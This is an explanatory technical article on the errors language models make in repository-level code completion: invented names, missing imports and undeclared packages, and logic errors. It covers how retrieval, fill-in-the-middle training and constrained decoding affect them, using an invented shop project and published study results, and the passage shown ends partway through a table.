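# Errors in repository-level code completion: their kinds, their causes and how to measure them

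## How a model completes code inside a project

Code completion is the feature of a code editor that predicts what a programmer is about to write and offers to insert it. The older form is a pop-up list of names that could come next. The newer form uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict how a text will continue, and can suggest a whole line or function. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the suggestion appears as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. The developer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or ignore it and keep typing. Completion was still the most widely used feature of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions* of October 2025.

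Most programs consist of many files, which together form a project or repository. Functions in one file call functions in others, and the model usually hasn't seen those other files during training, because it learned from public code and the project may be private or newer than its training data. Repository-level code completion is the task of filling in code where the right answer can depend on other files in the project.

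### An invented shop

The following Python project is invented. It belongs to an online shop, and three of its files matter here.

```python
# billing/rates.py
class RateTable:
    def lookup(self, region, on_date):
        """Tax rate in force in a region on a date."""
        ...

RATES = RateTable()

# billing/money.py
def round_amount(value, currency):
    """Round to the decimals the currency has. Yen has none."""
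    ...

# billing/invoice.py
from billing.rates import RATES

def invoice_total(lines, region, on_date, currency):
    # <- the cursor is here
```

At an earlier commit (a saved state of the project), `lookup` took only `region`. A developer is now writing `invoice_total`, and this is the body that ends up in the project:

```python
    subtotal = sum(line.amount for line in lines)
    rate = RATES.lookup(region, on_date)
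    return round_amount(subtotal * (1 + rate), currency)
```

The same commit adds `from billing.money import round_amount` at the top of `invoice.py`. Before the commit, the file mentions neither `lookup` nor `round_amount`. A model that sees only this file can work out that it should fetch a tax rate from `RATES`, but it has to guess the method's name.

### The task

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, a method for improving such completions, write one instance of the task as a tuple $(X_l, X_r, \mathcal{R}, y)$. The left context $X_l$ is the text before the cursor in the current file, here the import line and the function's header. The right context $X_r$ is whatever follows the cursor in that file. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining files, including `rates.py` and `money.py`, and $y$ is the reference completion, the code the developers actually wrote at that point. A search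 step, the retriever, picks a limited amount of text $C$ from $\mathcal{R}$, and the model $\mathcal{M}$ then produces its candidate $\hat{y}$ from $C$ joined to the left context:

$$\hat{y} \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid C \oplus X_l)$$

One definition counts a completion as repository-level when the evidence for it lies elsewhere in the project, regardless of how much code is to be completed. The single line `rate = RATES.lookup(region, on_date)` qualifies because its evidence is in `rates.py`, while a forty-line sorting routine that uses nothing from the project does not. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark for the task, built from real Python projects, which accordingly mixes single lines, single calls and whole function bodies.

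A test by Wang and colleagues shows how much the other files matter. It used 2,124 Python lines from a benchmark in which every answer needs information from another file. Given only the text before the cursor, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, an open model that is tiny by current standards, reproduced 6% of the reference lines exactly. With the best of the existing search methods they tried, it reproduced 32%. Current large models would score differently, but they too cannot reliably produce a private method name that isn't in their input.

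### Before and after the cursor

A language model ordinarily reads from left to right and continues where the text stops. But a programmer often types in the middle of a file, where the new code also has to fit the code below the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle trains the model to generate the missing code from the text on both sides of the cursor. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) describe how the software company JetBrains did this for its own completion model. They cut half of the training files at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then put the suffix first, the prefix second and the middle last. The model still reads from left to right, but it has already read the code that follows the middle by the time it reaches the middle.

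Random cuts make odd gaps, so a later training stage used gaps of at most 700 characters that a programmer might leave, such as the body of a function or a loop. That stage also added snippets from other project files. Afterwards the model wrote seven or eight lines on average, down from sixteen. This matters because a completion that runs past the end of its block is usually wrong.

Models trained for conversation are bad at completing code at the cursor. GitHub reports that they insert code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor and overwrite the code after it. Some research setups leave the code after the cursor out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues prompted all six of their models with only the code before the cursor, then used the code after it to choose among the candidates. In one of their cases, the most common candidate was `get_by_id(1)`, but the later code referred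 to `order1.id`. Scoring each candidate by how probable it made the later code led to the correct choice, `get_by_id(order1.id)`.

### Searching the other files

The tool cannot give the model the whole project, so it has to choose what to include. JetBrains's model takes at most 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for the file, the snippets and the answer together. Larger models have room for far more, but longer inputs take more time to process, and the developer needs the completion while typing. Pavlichenko and colleagues set a target of answering 90% of requests within half a second, and report about 400 milliseconds for a typical request and 700 at busy hours.

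The crudest way to choose context is to include whatever files the developer has had open recently. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest in choosing context, reports that most editors on the market do this, in the organisers' experience. It works when the developer has just been reading the relevant file, such as `money.py`. Otherwise, the tool needs retrieval, which means searching the project for snippets to add to the prompt. There are two main types of retrieval.

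Lexical retrieval looks for shared words. Zhang and colleagues cut every file into overlapping windows of 20 lines, took the last 20 lines before the cursor as the query, and ranked the windows by the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two snippets share divided by the number of distinct words they have between them:

$$J(q, c) = \frac{|S_q \cap S_c|}{|S_q \cup S_c|}$$

In the shop, the text before the cursor has eleven distinct words, counting `rates` and `RATES` separately. The line `def lookup(self, region, on_date)` has five, and three of them (`def`, `region`, `on_date`) also occur in the text before the cursor, so it scores 3/13, or 0.23. The line `def round_amount(value, currency)` shares only `def` and `currency`, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. If there is room for only one snippet, `round_amount` is left out, although the completion needs both functions.

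BM25, the standard formula for searching by words, refines this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion*, who tested retrieval on the code behind the messaging service WeChat, give it for a query of words $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a function $f$ as

$$\text{score}(q, f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{N - df_i + 0.5}{df_i + 0.5} \cdot \frac{tf_i\,(k+1)}{tf_i + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{len_f}{len_{avg}}\right)}$$

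where $N$ is the number of functions in the collection, $df_i$ the number that contain the word, and $tf_i$ how often it occurs in $f$. The logarithm makes rare words count for more: among 1,000 functions, a word that occurs in 9 of them gets a weight of about 4.6 and a word that occurs in 200 gets 1.4. The fraction on the right gives repeated words a diminishing return and marks down long functions, with $k$ and $b$ setting how strongly.

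Semantic retrieval aims to match code by meaning. A second, smaller model turns each snippet into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that snippets with similar purposes get similar embeddings. The tool embeds the unfinished code in the same way and picks the snippets whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. This can find a function that does the same job in different words, but it takes more computation than word overlap, which is why Pavlichenko and colleagues chose word overlap.

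Yang and colleagues report that BM25 and the best of four embedding models retrieved entirely different snippets for 64 of their 100 test functions, and that combining the two gave the best completions for most of the larger models they tried. They also tested a simpler method, in which a model lists the names in the unfinished code that need explaining and their definitions are then fetched. This helped too, though less than retrieving similar code did. In the shop example, it should find `RATES`, which appears in the import line, but it would miss `round_amount`, which doesn't appear in `invoice.py` yet.

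All these searches share a weakness, which is that they use the existing code as the query, while the tool needs information that helps with the code still to be written. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which the search missed the definition of a project function because the unfinished code did not resemble it, and the model then called the function with plausible but wrong parameters. They searched again with the model's incorrect draft added to the query, and this second search found the definition.

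### From prompt to suggestion

The tool then assembles the prompt, the text that the model reads. Zhang and colleagues gave up to half of it to snippets, each with its file path, and placed the closest match last, next to the unfinished code. Copilot's prompt has more parts. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) lists recently viewed snippets, the current file with line numbers, the developer's latest edits, and finally the line with the cursor. The cursor goes last for speed. It moves with almost every keystroke, and the server can reuse its work from the previous request as long as everything before the cursor stays the same.

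Some of the preparation can happen before a completion is requested. *SpecAgent* (2025) builds the cross-file context for each file in the background, so this adds no waiting time. It refreshes the context only after substantial changes to the project, so the stored context can be out of date.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, takes one, adds it to the text and starts again, so the probability of a whole completion is a product:

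$$P(\hat{y} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Greedy decoding means taking the most likely token every time. It doesn't check names against a list of the methods that exist, so after `RATES.` the model can write a probable name that isn't a real method. Because the model assembles names from pieces, it can also misspell them; GitHub gives an example in which a model wrote `dataet` for `dataset`. Greedy decoding can also miss a correct answer that the model is able to give. When Wang and colleagues drew ten completions at random from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the correct line was among them up to 18 percentage points more often than greedy decoding produced it.

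Finally, the editor may shorten the model's suggestion or not show it at all. JetBrains editors cut a suggestion off at the end of the current block. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that they show only a third of the completions that still fit the text before the cursor when they arrive, and that developers accept about 30% of the ones shown.

### Completion and agents

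An agent, as VS Code's *Understand AI agents* uses the term, works in a loop. When asked to add validation to a form, it finds the form, reads the related code and tests, makes the change, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. Agents can look up a definition and correct themselves, as Wang and colleagues note, but they take far longer than a developer will wait while typing. An agent that called a missing method would probably get an error on its first test run. A completion is generated in one attempt, and the first check on it is the developer reading it.

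Microsoft's teams define completion as a strict continuation of the text at the cursor. Their new Copilot model goes slightly further and can return several edits at once, some of them elsewhere in the file or in another file. It still does not run any code.

### Three kinds of error, and their causes

A non-existent reference is a function, method, parameter, variable or module named in the completion that cannot be found in the current state of the project or its installed libraries:

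```python
    rate = RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)   # the method is called lookup
```

A missing dependency is something real that the completion needs and does not bring in:

```python
    return round_amount(subtotal * (1 + rate), currency)   # nothing imports round_amount
```

A logic error is code whose names all resolve and which runs, but does something other than what was wanted:

```python
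    return round_amount(subtotal * (1 - rate), currency)   # subtracts the tax
```

With a subtotal of 100 and a rate of 0.2, the last of these bills the customer 80 instead of 120. The missing dependency differs from the other errors because the completed line matches the reference line word for word. Edit similarity, a score for how closely a completion matches the reference text, would therefore not detect it. The error is a missing line at the top of the file, which a model cannot add if it can only insert text at the cursor.

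These names are error labels, which describe the visible kind of mistake. A root cause is the condition which, if changed, would have made the completion correct. A label alone cannot explain the root cause, though Yang and colleagues, who had developers tick nearly the same three labels in a survey, hoped the labels would help to explain the "root causes" of poor completions. For example, the model may have written `RATES.get_rate` because the search never found `rates.py`, in which case adding the definition of `lookup` to the prompt would correct the completion. Or the definition may have been in the prompt and the model wrote a more common name anyway, in which case a better search would not help.

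The same cause can also produce errors with different labels. If the search misses `money.py`, the model may invent `round_currency(...)`, which does not exist, or write `round(total, 2)`, which runs but puts decimals on a bill in yen. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*. To place an order, a model should have called `processPurchase`, from an imported class, but it called `processData`, a method in the current file. The error is labelled a mistake of logic, but they attribute it to the model's attending to the local file and ignoring the rest of the project.

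## References to functions that do not exist

A non-existent reference such as `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` looks plausible, and a developer who hasn't opened `rates.py` lately might accept it. Checking whether a name exists requires an exact test. A name resolves when the language's rules lead from it to a definition in the current state of the project or its installed libraries. For `RATES.get_rate`, Python finds the object `RATES`, then looks for `get_rate` on that object, its class and any classes that class inherits from.

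The search has to cover the whole project. The call to `round_amount` without an import is a missing dependency, because the function exists in `money.py`. The search also has to start from the right object. `RATES.get_rate` would still be a non-existent reference even if the shop had a table of shipping costs with a `get_rate` method.

In the shop, the error can take these forms:

```python
# method: RateTable has lookup
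rate = RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)

# function: money.py has round_amount
return round_currency(subtotal * (1 + rate), currency)

# keyword argument: the parameter is on_date
rate = RATES.lookup(region, date=on_date)

# variable: the local name is rate
return round_amount(subtotal * (1 + tax_rate), currency)

# module: the file is money.py
from billing.rounding import round_amount
```

Python loads a file with an invented method, function, argument or variable normally, and raises an error only when it reaches the line. An invented module stops the whole file from loading. In Java, the compiler rejects unknown names before the program runs. (Models also invent the names of whole packages, which the next section covers.)

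Models also invent arguments for well-known functions. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in which the older model CodeGen wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`. The function is part of Python's standard library and accepts days and weeks, but it has no `year` parameter.

Studies define this error differently, so their counts are hard to compare. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), classifies undeclared variables and missing members of an object as "invalid reference errors", but groups wrong parameters with missing imports in another category. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use one category for both undefined names and names that exist but were not imported.

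### Names that are hard to judge

Some attributes are created only while a program runs, so static analysis, which examines code without running it, can miss them. Python's standard parser for command-line options builds an object with one attribute per option, and no class definition lists those attributes. *STALL+* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of code completion with static analysis, gives an example in which the right answer was `args.rand_seed` but the analyser could not see that attribute. An analyser's list of names is good evidence of what exists, but it can be incomplete.

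Other names exist only after a build. *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of Protocol Buffers, which generates classes from the description of a message format, and Lombok, which adds methods to Java classes. The code these tools produce may not be in the repository. Suppose the shop describes its invoices in a file `invoice.proto`, and a developer has just added a field `tax_id` there. It makes sense to count what the build produces from the current files as part of the project's current state. The attribute `tax_id` then exists, even if the editor still has the classes from the previous build and underlines the name in red.

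The C++ preprocessor rewrites a program's text before the compiler reads it, following rules called macros. A macro can join `get_` and `rate` into a function name, so a text search for `get_rate` finds nothing even though the call compiles. The preprocessor can also include a function on Windows and leave it out on Linux. A fair check for nonexistent functions therefore has to examine the code after preprocessing with the developer's build settings.

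A name that has been removed from the repository is a non-existent reference, even if an old snippet in the prompt still shows it. This also applies to libraries. For example, `torch.matrix_rank` worked in early versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch, but in version 2.0 the function is called `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. A call such as `RATES.lookup(region)`, which leaves out an argument that the method now requires, is an outdated call instead, because the method still exists.

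The hardest case is a call to a function that the developer means to write next, since many programmers write the call before the function. Suppose the model suggests `subtotal = apply_discount(subtotal)` and the repository has no such function. The completion may go on to define `apply_discount`, so a checker should wait for the whole completion before looking up the name. If the completion doesn't define it, the checker will flag the call. But the call is a mistake only if the developer didn't plan to write the function, and a checker can't determine that.

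### How the model arrives at a wrong name

A model that completes code has learned from a great deal of public code how programmers name things. After `RATES.` it ranks the possible next tokens by how well they fit those habits and the text in the prompt. Suppose that `rates.py` is not in the prompt, and that the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
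|---|---|---|
| `RATES.` | `get_` | 0.50 |
| `RATES.` | `look` | 0.04 |
| `RATES.get_` | `rate` | 0.70 |
| `RATES.look` | `up` | 0.90 |

The model writes `get_rate` with probability 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, and `lookup` with probability 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036. Once it has written the token `get_`, the name can no longer be `lookup`, and the model has to finish some name that begins with `get_`. Each further token can have high probability because `get_rate` is an ordinary name, and ordinary decoding does not check whether the function exists.

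Models are especially likely to get long, project-specific names wrong because they have to generate them as several tokens. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time gets a five-token name right only 59% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that models' accuracy in predicting the next name falls sharply as the number of tokens in it grows.

The published cases fit this account. In one task that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, the project had a function called `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, but the model PanGu-α wrote `generate_default_schema()`, a shorter and more common-sounding name that begins the same way. In a 2024 case, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write a function that removes noise from an image and then adjusts it. It called `reduce_noise`, but the project's function was `denoising.denoise`.

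A snippet in the prompt can supply the misleading pattern. *RLCoder* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training the retriever, describes a completion in the Neo4j database's Python driver. A `keys` method returned a list built from an attribute `__keys`. The retriever had fetched a snippet with a `values` method, and the model used an attribute `__values`, which doesn't exist. Without the snippet, the same model completed the code correctly. The invented name followed the project's convention, so a reviewer would have had to check the class to notice the error.

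These errors make up a larger share of failures when code depends on a project. In 2024, Bi, Wan and colleagues, in *Iterative Refinement of Project-Level Code Context for Precise Code Generation*, compared 85 Python tasks that needed nothing from the surrounding project with 145 tasks that did. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote ten solutions for each. It worked alone on the self-contained tasks and had five retrieved snippets for the others. At least one of the ten solutions passed the tests for 54% of the self-contained tasks and 40% of the project-dependent ones. The failures divided like this:

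| Share of failed solutions | Self-contained | Project-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined names and misused functions | 21% | 64% |
| Errors at run time or failed tests | 72% | 34% |

The 64% includes mistakes with real functions, such as leaving out a required argument, so it is not the share of non-existent references. Bi and colleagues also gave each failed solution a single label, so a logic error could go uncounted if the same solution had an undefined name. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, so the percentages don't show how often current models fail. The shift between the columns is still easy to explain, because a self-contained function contains hardly any private names to guess.

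One remedy is to check the finished code, look up the definitions related to each error message, and have the model try again. In one experiment, a single round cut undefined-name errors from 5,133 to 1,042. Searching again by similarity, without the error messages, removed few of these errors. An agent has time for such rounds, but there usually isn't time when a completion has to appear within half a second.

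### Allowing only names that exist

Constrained decoding checks names while the model is writing them. Monitor-guided decoding, by Agrawal and colleagues, is an early version for whole projects. It uses a language server, the kind of program that fills an editor's pop-up list of names. When the text ends in an object and a dot, the monitor queries the language server for the names that can follow. In the shop, the text ends in `RATES.`, the server infers that `RATES` is a `RateTable`, and it returns `lookup` (leaving aside the methods that every Python object has).

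The monitor then changes the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens. If $\ell_k$ is the score of token $k$, the new score is

$$\ell'_k = \begin{cases} \ell_k & \text{if token } k \text{ can begin or continue a permitted name} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a probability of zero, so the model cannot choose `get_` but can still choose `look`. After `look`, the monitor allows only `up`, the rest of the name. Once the name is complete, the monitor stops restricting tokens until the next dot. The model stays unchanged, and the language server can use every file and library, including those that would never fit into the prompt.

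Agrawal and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,420 Java methods from 100 projects, with prompts that stopped at a dot inside the method, and gave each model six attempts. For SantaCoder, a small open model of the time, the monitor raised the chance that at least one attempt compiled from 60% to 73%. The share of the developers' code that the best attempt reproduced before its first difference rose only from 32% to 34%. The monitor removed many compiler errors, but most of the repaired code still differed from what the developers had written.

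Liu and colleagues compared this filter with simply putting the right information in the prompt. On single lines that depend on other files, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reproduced the reference exactly in the following share of cases:

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Filter on names | 16.0% | 33.1% |
| Outlines of the imported files in the prompt | 27.8% | 44.2% |
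| Outlines and filter | 28.0% | 46.5% |

The outlines list the classes in the imported files, with their variables and method signatures. They help more than the filter because the model reads them before it writes the first token of the name, and because they show both a method's name and how to call it. With the outlines, the filter still improves results slightly in Java. In Python, it barely increases exact matches and lowers the average edit similarity from 72.6% to 70.8%.

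Liu and colleagues trace the Python losses to names that the analyser misses or misreads. In the `args.rand_seed` example, the filter ruled out the correct attribute, so the model used the object's internal dictionary instead. In another example, the model had written the `f` that comes before the opening quotation mark of a Python formatted string. The analyser took it for the start of a name, and the completion became `frozenset`.

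Later systems check types as well as names. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. The filter accepts a token only if some continuation would give a program with consistent types. It can therefore reject a real method that returns text where the program needs a number. *SemanticForge* (2025) uses a constraint solver to discard invalid candidates during generation, and reports that this removed 89% of type errors and increased waiting time by 6%. Other systems restrict generation to narrower lists, such as the names of real packages in *PackMonitor* (2026).

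The time added by filtering varies a lot. Mündler and colleagues' filter increased the typical answer time by 39% on one set of problems and 52% on another. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), filtering out invented library features raised the average answer time from 22 seconds to 35. These times are for whole answers, but even a 40% increase would be hard to fit into completion at the cursor. Such a filter also needs the model's probabilities for every token, which commercial services generally don't expose, so in practice the company that runs the model has to build it in.

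### What takes the place of a blocked name

The filter guarantees that a name exists, but not that it is the right one. When `lookup` is the only method available, blocking `get_rate` leads to the correct call. But suppose that `RateTable` also had a method `get_regions`, and that the model gives `regions` a probability of 0.02 after `get_`. The filter now allows `get_` because a real name begins with it, and the model picks `get_` (probability 0.50) over `look` (0.04) 93% of the time. The filter then blocks `rate`, so the model can only complete the call as `RATES.get_regions`, a real method unrelated to the task.

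*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on the PyTorch function from earlier. The developer needs the rank of a matrix, and a comment in the file gives the PyTorch version as 2.0. Without a filter, the model's most probable completion is the removed name `matrix_rank`, followed by the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` at 19%. The filter raises the probability of the unrelated `matrix_power` from 0.2% to 58%. It lets the model write `matrix_`, because other real functions begin that way, and only then blocks `rank`.

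Their solution is to let the decoder go back. The aim is that blocking some names should leave the proportions between the remaining whole names as they were:

$$P(s \mid c) = \frac{P(s)\,c(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,c(s')}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the model's original probability for the whole sequence $s$, and $c(s)$ is 1 if the sequence is valid and 0 if it isn't. In the shop, `lookup` has a probability of 0.036 and `get_regions` has 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, so `lookup` should be chosen 78% of the time. The ordinary filter chooses it 7% of the time because it rescales the probabilities one token at a time, before accounting for how unlikely a valid continuation is after `get_`. AdapTrack tracks how much valid probability remains after each token. When that amount drops sharply, as it does after `matrix_`, AdapTrack usually deletes the token and draws another.

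They tested the method on functions that the library TensorFlow moved to longer names in its second version. The table gives the share of cases in which Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model, wrote exactly the right name for the second version:

| Test | No filter | Filter | Filter that can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 short wrapper functions | 7% | 18% | 55% |
| 1,000 real files from GitHub | 22% | 36% | 49% |

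Although the ordinary filter let through only real TensorFlow names, more than four in five answers on the wrapper functions were wrong. Going back helped a great deal, but about half the answers were still wrong in both tests.

Mündler and colleagues report better results for larger models on short, self-contained problems. With Gemma 2 27B, 26 solutions compiled only because the filter intervened, and 17 of them also passed their tests. With Qwen2.5 32B, 15 of 21 such solutions passed. These counts include other repairs, such as adding a missing return statement, so they don't give a success rate for invented names alone. Some interventions did not help. When the filter stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, the model wrote `.toString` and then an endless chain of further calls.

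Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment with the same six models and found that the filter made them worse. At the lowest temperature (the setting for randomness), Qwen2.5 32B solved 82% of one problem set without the filter and 72% with it. The two studies applied the filter differently. Mündler and colleagues used it only on solutions that didn't compile without it, to imitate a filter that supports the whole language. Biagiola and colleagues left it on throughout, so it also rejected valid code that used imports, classes defined by the programmer, or calls to functions that appear further down in the file, none of which it supports. The smallest model wrote 4,231 solutions that compiled, and the filter would have rejected 982 of them.

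One of those solutions called `isPalindrome` and defined it a few lines later, which TypeScript permits. This is one of the hard cases above, a call to a function that the model has yet to write. With the filter on, the model had written `is` when the filter blocked the rest of the name, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The filter turned correct code into a program that compiled but gave wrong answers.

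How well constrained decoding works depends largely on the quality of the filter. When Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration language whose syntax a filter can cover completely, constrained decoding beat ordinary decoding at every model size. Code inside a project is much harder to cover. The TypeScript filter cannot yet run on whole repositories because it does not support imports or user-defined classes.

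Even with a perfect list of names, the model still has to choose the right one. In one of Liu and colleagues' Python cases, the filter kept the correct method, `strip`, available. The model gave it a probability of 0.06 and chose `normalize`, another real method. It chose `strip` only when the prompt described the imported files. Such an error can be worse for a developer than an invented name, because the editor won't flag a method that exists.

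## Missing external dependencies

Developers use the phrase "missing dependency" for three situations, in all of which the thing that the completion needs does exist. The file may lack an import line, the completion may ignore a project function that it should have called, or the code may rely on a package that the project doesn't declare. (A package is a library that someone publishes for others to install.)

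The table shows what Python reports in each situation, with two non-existent references for comparison. `total` stands for `subtotal * (1 + rate)`, and `invoice_rounding` is an invented package name.

| Completion | What is wrong | What Python reports |
|---|---|---|
| `round_amount(total, currency)` | No import line | `NameError: name 'round_amount' is not defined` |
| `round(total, 2)` | Ignores the project's `round_amount` | Nothing |
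| `from babel.numbers import get_currency_precision` | Real package, not on this machine | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'babel'` |
| `round_currency(total, currency)` | No such function | `NameError: name 'round_currency' is not defined` |
| `from invoice_rounding import round_total` | No such package | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'invoice_rounding'` |

Python gives the same error message for a function that wasn't imported as for one that doesn't exist. It also gives the same message for a package that isn't installed as for one that was never published. Telling these errors apart requires looking for the definition, which for a package means searching the registry, the public catalogue that installers download from (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript).

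### Absent import lines

An import is missing when code uses a name defined in another module, but nothing in the current file links the name to that module. In the shop example, the call `round_amount(total, currency)` fails the first time Python runs it, and adding the import at the top of `invoice.py` fixes the error. No import would fix `round_currency`, because no module defines it.

C and C++ have include lines instead, and the compiler checks them before the program can run. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) shows a program in which GPT-4.1-mini declared two `uint32_t` variables without including `<cstdint>`, the header that defines this type. Some versions of the C++ standard library bring that header in through `<iostream>`, which the program did include, so the same program can compile on one machine and fail to compile on another.

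That example comes from the largest count of such errors so far. Nogueira and colleagues took solutions by seven models to 1,651 programming-contest problems, in four languages, and kept the 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled the errors. On a sample of compilation errors that two experts had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs exactly in 84% to 91% of cases, depending on the language. The labels separate a missing import from a call to a function that nobody defined:

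| Language | Missing import, share of compilation errors | Undefined function, share of compilation errors |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 56.6% | 6.8% |
| C | 35.5% | 16.8% |
| Rust | 20.5% | 1.4% |
| Java | 8.1% | 1.8% |

The differences come largely from the languages. A C++ program needs an include line even to print text, while Java and Rust import the most common tools automatically. The model matters just as much. In C++, missing includes made up 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compilation errors, but only one of the 102 from GPT-oss-120B, the newest model in the study. The 56.6% figure therefore mostly reflects older models.

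Asking the models to reason step by step before writing lowered the C++ share from 56.6% to 40.7%. A plausible explanation is that a model writes a program from top to bottom, so it must choose the include lines before writing the code that needs them. Planning the program first would help, and GPT-oss-120B always reasons before it answers. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that differences in training data could also explain the gap between models, since many published contest solutions leave out the include lines.

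They also showed the models the error message and let them try again. The missing-import error disappeared in about 80% of cases, but only 12% of the programs then passed all their tests. Most of the programs had other errors that the compiler error had hidden.

All of these were complete single-file programs written entirely by the model. A completion begins in a file that already has import lines, so these shares can't serve as estimates for completion. If an import is missing, the model can't add it from the cursor, but the editor often can by looking up where the project defines `round_amount`. This problem rarely shows up in benchmarks because they cut the gap out of a finished file that already contains the import.

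### Project functions that the completion ignores

Suppose the model finishes `invoice_total` like this:

```python
    return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), 2)
```

The project has a function for rounding money, the developers' own code calls it, and the completion does the job another way. `round` is built into Python, so every name resolves and no error message follows. The results depend on the currency:

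| Bill before rounding | `round(x, 2)` | `round_amount(x, currency)` |
|---|---|---|
| 23.988 euros | 23.99 | 23.99 |
| 2,198.9 yen | 2,198.9 | 2,199 |
| 1.234 Kuwaiti dinars | 1.23 | 1.234 |

The yen has no decimals, so nobody can pay nine tenths of one. The dinar has three, so the customer paying in dinars is charged slightly too little. A reviewer could call this a missing dependency, because the completion omits `round_amount`, or a logic error, because the code runs but bills the wrong amount.

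To tell a missing dependency from a logic error, an annotator can run the completion and the project function it ignored on the same inputs, covering everything the project accepts. If the results differ on any input, the annotator labels the completion a logic error and notes the ignored function as a possible cause. Otherwise, the annotator labels it a missing dependency.

Under this rule, the label depends on the project. If the shop sold only in euros, `round(x, 2)` would be a missing dependency. The invoices would be right, but the project would round money in two places, and a later correction to `round_amount` wouldn't reach them. If the shop then started selling in Japan, suggesting the same line would be a logic error. It is already a logic error in the actual shop, because `invoice_total` takes `currency` as a parameter and so has to work for more than one currency. The completion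 also never uses that parameter, which a reviewer can notice without reading `money.py`.

Counts of compiler errors and crashes leave out these cases. Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because judging those requires knowing what the programmer intended. Finding an ignored function automatically requires comparing the project functions used in the completion with those used in the reference.

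### Packages that the project does not declare

A project lists the packages it needs in a configuration file, such as `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml` in Python, and an installer downloads the listed packages. If the code imports a package that exists but isn't on the list, the project has an undeclared dependency.

Suppose the model writes this in the shop:

```python
from babel.numbers import get_currency_precision
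    ...
    return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), get_currency_precision(currency))
```

Babel is a real package with data about languages and currencies, and this code formats yen without decimals. The developer never installed Babel directly, but it came with Sphinx, a documentation tool that depends on it, so the code works on the developer's laptop. The shop's server doesn't have Sphinx, so Python stops there with `No module named 'babel'`. Running the code on the laptop couldn't have revealed this error, so a test has to start from a machine that has only the declared packages.

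Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, ran this kind of test on whole projects. They gave 100 prompts to each of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini), which produced 300 projects in Python, JavaScript and Java. The prompts asked for a complete list of dependencies with versions. The researchers then tried to run each project on a standard Ubuntu machine with only the packages the agent had declared, resetting the machine between projects.

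Of the 300 projects, 205 ran (68.3%). The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Although the paper's subtitle mentions "dependency gaps", undeclared packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs in the code, such as wrong file paths and variables without a value, caused 50, and another 16 projects were too malformed to run.

Vangala and colleagues also report that, on average, 13.5 times as many packages are present when a program runs as were declared. In one machine-learning project, the agent declared three packages (scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib) and the program loaded 52. Most of the other 49 are packages that the declared three need, and the installer fetches them automatically. The only one the agent should have added was numpy, which the code imported directly, and even that was installed along with the others. The 13.5 figure is also unreliable,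 since it is the average of three multipliers, one per language, and the paper gives the Python multiplier as 12.3 in one place and 2.5 in another.

Writing the list from finished code is a harder test of what a model knows about packages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DI-BENCH*, collected 581 GitHub projects in four languages and deleted the dependency lists from their configuration files. A model read the code and wrote the lists back, and then the project's own tests ran. The lists cover outside packages and also internal dependencies, since many Rust and C# projects consist of several parts that must declare each other. These are the best results on the smaller projects, those under about 120,000 tokens:

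| Language | Best model | Projects that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | DeepSeek V3 | 54% |
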